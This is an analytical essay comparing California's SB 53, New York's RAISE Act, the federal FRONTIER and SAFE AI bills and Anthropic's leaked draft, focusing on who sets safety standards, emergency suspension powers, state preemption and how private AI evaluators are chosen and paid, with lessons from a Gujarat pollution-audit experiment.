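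| Law or bill | Who decides what is safe enough | Outside check on the developer | Who can stop a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | None required | Nobody | None |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer, subject to a state office's rules | None required | Nobody | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A licensed evaluator, using a broad test in the bill | An evaluator the developer hires | The commerce secretary | Displaces laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
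| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | No binding federal standard | Independent evaluators | The federal government | Keeps stronger laws |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The Commerce Department | Government testers inside the company | The commerce secretary | Keeps stronger laws |
| Anthropic's draft, leaked in October | No federal agency | Evaluators without a licence | A court, if the government proves its case | Displaces some laws |

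### State laws that hold a company to its own plan

California's SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It kept the duty to disclose but dropped most of the duties that developers had fought. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger.

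The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A court can then decide whether the company followed its framework, but not whether the framework was adequate. A company that did one week of testing has broken the law if it promised two weeks, but not if it promised one. No official can block a model's release. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them. This is close to Schoenbrod's proposal that agencies draft rules for legislators to vote on, though it covers only definitions.

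New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025, went further than California's law by forbidding companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to remove the ban and make the act resemble California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can make rules, so New York can adjust its requirements faster than California can.

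Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, dates the bill's passage to a few weeks before the first big federal draft. By then, Congress was interested partly in what the states had done.

### What the FRONTIER Act leaves open

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released that draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it was 269 pages long and also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill that covers only advanced models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

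The bill has three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report with each release and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer must also publish a framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it does. A "very large" one must hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether the framework is adequate. To count as very large, a company needs more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so this duty would probably apply to only a handful of companies.

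Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". Suppose one evaluator expects a model to bring $30 billion in benefits and puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 per cent. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. A second evaluator who expects the same benefits but puts the chance at 5 per cent expects a loss of $50 billion and fails it. Nobody has the data to show which is right. The test also lets benefits to a company's customers and shareholders offset the danger to people who never use the model.

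Under Schoenbrod's distinction, this is a goal rather than a rule, and the bill does little to make developers meet it. A company can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an evaluator, give it access or report back on the evaluator's recommendations. The report must describe the corrective action the company has taken or "intends to take", and the evaluator then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill does not clearly penalise a company that honestly reports that it will do very little. Officials might fill this gap, because they must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

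The limits of rulemaking power under the FRONTIER Act are uncertain. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, which have to identify each developer's own risk thresholds. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, calls this power "narrow". But a minimum requirement could specify how high a threshold may be, and a company that objected would ask a judge whether Congress had meant to allow that.

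Congress would keep firmer control over which companies the law covers. The under secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but may not lower them. If developers learn to get the same ability from half the computation each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations now will need a quarter of that in two years, and its developer will fall outside the law unless Congress lowers the threshold. Lowi would have approved of making legislators decide how far a law reaches, but this clause lets officials narrow its reach without Congress's approval.

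The revenue test also leaves a gap, because a "large" developer must have had both $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not need a framework or an auditor, and would not have to report on the risks of using its own models internally. California's revenue test has the same gap.

Commerce would have 180 days to write the main rules, which is quick for a process that includes public comment. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that one line in the definitions creates the under secretary's post, which the commerce secretary fills with no fixed term. The fees developers pay would cover only the cost of registering them, so licensing evaluators would depend on money from Congress. The duty to hire an evaluator starts a year after officials license the first one,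 so an office without staff could postpone the bill's main safeguard indefinitely, much as the late European standards helped to postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

### Six weeks without a judge

The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The House of Representatives text defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which doesn't require the disaster itself to be close. A material chance today that a model will help someone make a weapon in three years might qualify. But a judge could read "imminent" more strictly, because otherwise the word adds almost nothing.

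The secretary would start with a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but without notice if the danger was too urgent. The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from then to decide. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. To keep the model off the market after that, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written reasons before the provisional one expired. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a fresh finding.

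A federal court in Washington could review whether the secretary had acted lawfully and for good reasons in issuing the final order. It could review the provisional order only if the company argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose more than six weeks of sales before a judge considered whether the danger was real. When competitors release models within weeks of one another, a company could lose its lead in that time, so the secretary might get it to agree to something else just by threatening a provisional order.

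But the bill would also restrict the executive by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could go straight to court to stop any other attempt. Whitford (2026), in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*, reports that Trahan offered the bill as an alternative to a federal approach that was "ad hoc, opaque and blunt". She had a good case after the export controls of June 2026 took two Anthropic models off the market. However, an administration could still give another reason for limiting a model, such as keeping hacking tools from foreign governments, and argue that the restriction did not apply.

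### One national rule, or several state ones

The June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the clause. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but harmful overall because of its preemption (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*).

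The July bill narrowed the clause to disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. It left states free to protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the new version but said it still needed critical changes. But the narrower clause had no expiry date. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsor's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as ones the clause would displace.

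The bill's wording is less clear than the summary. It forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. California could argue that duties already in force are not new, while a developer could reply that "enforce" must refer to existing laws. Read literally, the bill might also still let a state ban the release of a dangerous model, because a ban is not a disclosure, auditing or reporting requirement. Courts would have to settle both points.

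The timing favours developers. Preemption has no separate start date, so it would begin when the president signed the bill, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. If the state laws were preempted immediately, nobody could enforce a framework in the meantime. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July bill also left out the June draft's protection for whistleblowers, so an employee could report an incident confidentially to the under secretary but would have no federal protection against being sacked for it.

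The sponsors justified preemption as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Fifty conflicting rules would burden a small company. The argument is weaker against the laws in California and New York, which require broadly similar documents and place their main duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. The federal bill is stricter in some respects. California allows 15 days to report most incidents, while the FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours, and state attorneys general could sue under the federal law as well. States would mainly lose the power to add requirements later, when they know more about what works.

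### The bills after the midterm elections

On 19 November, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, though she said the two were still talking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, require outside or government evaluation of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would displace stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call Trahan's bill the least prescriptive because it has no binding federal safety standard. Without one, developers and the independent evaluators the bill retains would largely judge whether models are safe.

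The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement is a licence, the kind of control over entry that Stigler thought industries would try to obtain. The bill would also turn the Trump administration's informal practice of approving releases into law, and private evaluators would supply the assessments.

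Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's revision. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes plans for safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Targeted News Service dates the fuller discussion draft to 2 December.

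This draft would give officials far more power than the others would. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. The federal testing centre could require a company to set and observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep people in charge of its research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

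Whether that would be wise depends on how dangerous such research is, and an agency that can respond to new evidence might handle it much better than a statute could. But a power to decide how fast a technology may improve is about as broad a delegation as Congress could make, and the present centre is too small and unsettled to use it. The emergency power would apply almost at once, but most of the measures would take effect after 18 months. That delay gives the government time to hire people, but it also gives developers time to build several more generations of models.

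The SAFE draft does more than its rivals for people who take no part in the negotiations, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue without first persuading an agency to act, although the remedy, as with any lawsuit, would come after the damage.

In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that negotiators on a separate Senate draft wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block models, and preemption of state laws. Judges or officials would have to work out what the duty of care required, as with the imagined duty on biological weapons.

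Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again under new Democratic majorities. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the party's interest in AI oversight. In June, Axios expected the Democrats' own framework to displace Trahan's bipartisan one if they won the House.

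### The bill that Anthropic wrote

Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October, after the company had circulated it confidentially in Congress. The draft sets fixed thresholds for the dangers it covers: more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It denies the Commerce Department the power to set safety standards and does not require evaluators to have a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

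This proposal looks much like what Lowi asked for. Congress would write the limits itself, officials would have little discretion to bargain over, and a judge would stand between the executive and a company. But a regulated company wrote the proposal, as trade associations wrote the codes of 1933, which is awkward if clear statutes are supposed to be the remedy for private lawmaking.

The figures themselves are poor evidence of a favour, because California's law and the July FRONTIER Act used them before the leak. Anthropic's draft would differ from the FRONTIER Act mainly in what it kept officials from doing. The figures do exclude a lot, though. If a model helped thieves take $900 million, or shut down hospitals and killed 40 patients, the harm would fall below both limits. As far as anyone has reported, so would the harm from the break-ins that led to the September accord.

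The fixed amounts are also less of a rule than they seem. They specify how big a disaster has to be, but not how likely it may be before a developer must act, or how many tests are enough to establish that likelihood. If neither Congress nor the Commerce Department settles those questions, the developer will, as it does under the European code of practice. The draft therefore reduces official discretion, as Lowi demanded, but passes it to the company instead of replacing it with the rule he also demanded. Kagan's example of a $5 trillion cap on telephone charges had the same weakness.

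Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company conceded one point, that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and said it would rewrite it. A better preemption clause would protect state laws, but it would not give the Commerce Department power to set standards or require evaluators to be licensed.

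The case for tight limits on the executive is stronger than the critics allowed. The export controls on Anthropic's models had shown that an administration could restrict models without a published standard. A president who can halt a model on a loose finding of danger can also punish a company for its politics or reward its rival. Even people who distrust AI companies may not want that. Anthropic's interest in being left alone coincides here with the public's interest in lawful government, much as Baptists and bootleggers both supported Sunday closing laws for different reasons.

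Requiring a court order need not cause much delay, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. Proof is a bigger obstacle, because the developer holds most of the evidence about a new model, and a government with weak powers to investigate could rarely show that a catastrophe was imminent. Congress could still require a court order but lower the burden of proof. The government might get a short order by showing reasonable grounds for concern, then test the model while the order was in force, before it had to prove more. The FRONTIER Act's written findings and expiry dates would fit easily into this scheme.

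The leak also provides some of the evidence that claims of capture usually lack, because it shows what a leading developer wanted when it did not expect the public to read the text. The requests mostly fit the theory that companies want weak rules. A company trying to shut out smaller competitors would more likely have asked for licences and a powerful agency. To prove capture rather than just an attempt at influence, critics would still have to show that Congress moved towards Anthropic's text because of Anthropic's efforts, and that this harmed the public.

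One hint of such influence is a report by Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that disagreements with Anthropic had put a bipartisan Senate agreement on hold, as relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* (2026). If the report is right, one company could delay a bill that the Senate majority leader supported. But the report relies on unnamed sources and leaves unclear what the disagreements were about, and a company might hold up a bill because it was too weak or too strong.

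### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act and the September accord all rely on private evaluators. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to please it. An evaluator with two clients, each paying $20 million a year, would lose half its income if a harsh report drove one of them to a competitor.

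The July FRONTIER Act has several defences against industry influence over evaluators. The under secretary could license evaluators only after finding them independent of the AI industry. An evaluator must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to negotiate the conclusions. An evaluator that approves inadequate precautions can lose its licence, and officials can order another assessment to check the first. For the yearly compliance audit, the auditor and developer may not have a financial stake in each other, and payment may not depend on the result.

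Those rules stop a company from paying for a particular answer, but it could still hire a more agreeable evaluator next year. The bill requires the developer to "retain" an evaluator, which seems to leave the choice to the company. Officials' power to prevent conflicts of interest might let them require companies to change evaluators every few years. If officials tried to assign evaluators themselves, a developer could fairly argue that Congress had not authorized them to.

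NetChoice, a technology trade group, opposed even these limited demands, telling Roll Call that the June draft had an "aggressive auditing regime" that could endanger trade secrets. The concern is legitimate, because an evaluator that works for several developers learns things about each that the others would like to know. The July bill lets companies impose security rules and requires the evaluator to report any serious restriction on what it could see.

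Licensing also has risks. An under secretary who disliked an evaluator's findings could threaten its licence, and, judging from Stigler's work on occupations, the first evaluators to qualify would probably want strict entry rules for later ones. Anthropic's draft avoids both problems by requiring no licence, but this lets a developer hire almost anyone who claims to be an evaluator. The SAFE draft avoids the payment problem by using government staff, but testers who spend years inside one company may come to adopt its point of view. Bank regulators, who place examiners in large banks, have long worried about this.

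### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

One large experiment tested whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, a court had ordered the more polluting factories to have a yearly outside audit. Each factory picked its own auditor and paid the fee. Auditors measured emissions and sent reports to the state's pollution regulator, which could fine a factory, cut off its water and electricity or close it.

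In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on 473 factories. They left about half under the old system. For the other half, chosen at random, they assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers repeat the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

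Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did, so auditors had falsely passed at least 52 per cent of factories. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

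The more honest reports were useful because the regulator could act on them. Factories under the new system then cut their emissions by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. This makes sense because the regulator reserved its severest penalties for extreme cases.

Duflo and her colleagues changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together, so we can't tell from their results how much random assignment would achieve alone. An engineer can check a smoke reading by putting another probe in the same chimney, but two competent AI evaluators may disagree about a model because no agreed instrument exists. Gujarat also had many auditors, while very few organisations can assess the most advanced models. With three evaluators and five developers, random assignment would soon pair the same ones again.

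Central payment would be easier to copy. The government could charge the largest developers a levy and pay evaluators from it, so that an evaluator's income no longer depended on any one company's goodwill. The FRONTIER Act already charges developers a registration fee, so its text would need only a small change. No published description of the current bills includes such a fund or random assignment.

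Congress has considered taking the choice of evaluator away from the industry being evaluated before. Banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and many top-rated securities collapsed in the financial crisis. In 2010 the Senate voted to have an official board assign the rating agencies. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced this with a study and left the next step to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which never set up the system. An industry that likes choosing its own evaluators will resist losing that choice, and few voters are likely to notice.

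### Competing private regulators

Some people want private bodies to write the rules for AI companies as well as check compliance. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete by finding cheaper or better methods, and the government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed.

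Hadfield and Clark argued that governments lack the skill and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while leaving the rules to the companies gives the public no say. They proposed a market in which elected governments would choose the goal and private money and talent would be drawn into finding the means. Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, supports the FRONTIER Act for this reason. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said that freezing perfect rules in place wouldn't work and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

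The July bill goes some way towards such a market. Each licence applicant proposes its own tests and methods, and the under secretary decides whether they are adequate, so two evaluators could work in different ways. If an evaluator uses outdated tests, officials can replace that evaluator without waiting for Congress to amend a schedule. This addresses the problem of writing fixed rules for a technology that keeps changing.

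This scheme also answers part of Lowi's complaint. He objected to private groups making law when the legislature had not said what it wanted, and here the legislature would have to set the goal. A maximum accident rate for self-driving cars would be specific enough. But the FRONTIER Act's test, that benefits should outweigh catastrophic risk, is so loose that the private regulators would be choosing the goal as well as pursuing it.

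Competition is also risky because AI companies would be the customers and might prefer the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to withdraw that regulator's licence when its results are bad. This should work for car accidents, which are frequent enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a careful regulator keeps the chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent a year for each client, and a lax one allows 1 per cent. If each has five clients for ten years, the careful one has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record (0.999⁵⁰), and the lax one still has a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰). After a decade the government would probably be unable to tell them apart.

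The bill weakens the other source of discipline, the fear of being sued. People could sue a licensed evaluator over a catastrophe only if its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, and the victim would need clear and convincing evidence of that. Without some protection, perhaps no insurer would cover an evaluator and no evaluator would take the work. But a careless evaluator would risk its licence and little else, which is much less accountability than Freedman described.

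Officials would therefore need another way to find out which evaluators are good. They could give each evaluator a model with a hidden dangerous ability and see which ones find it. American medical laboratories already take similar tests, on samples whose contents the examiners know in advance. The under secretary could probably make such a test a condition of the licence, since the July bill allows any rule reasonably necessary to run the licensing system.
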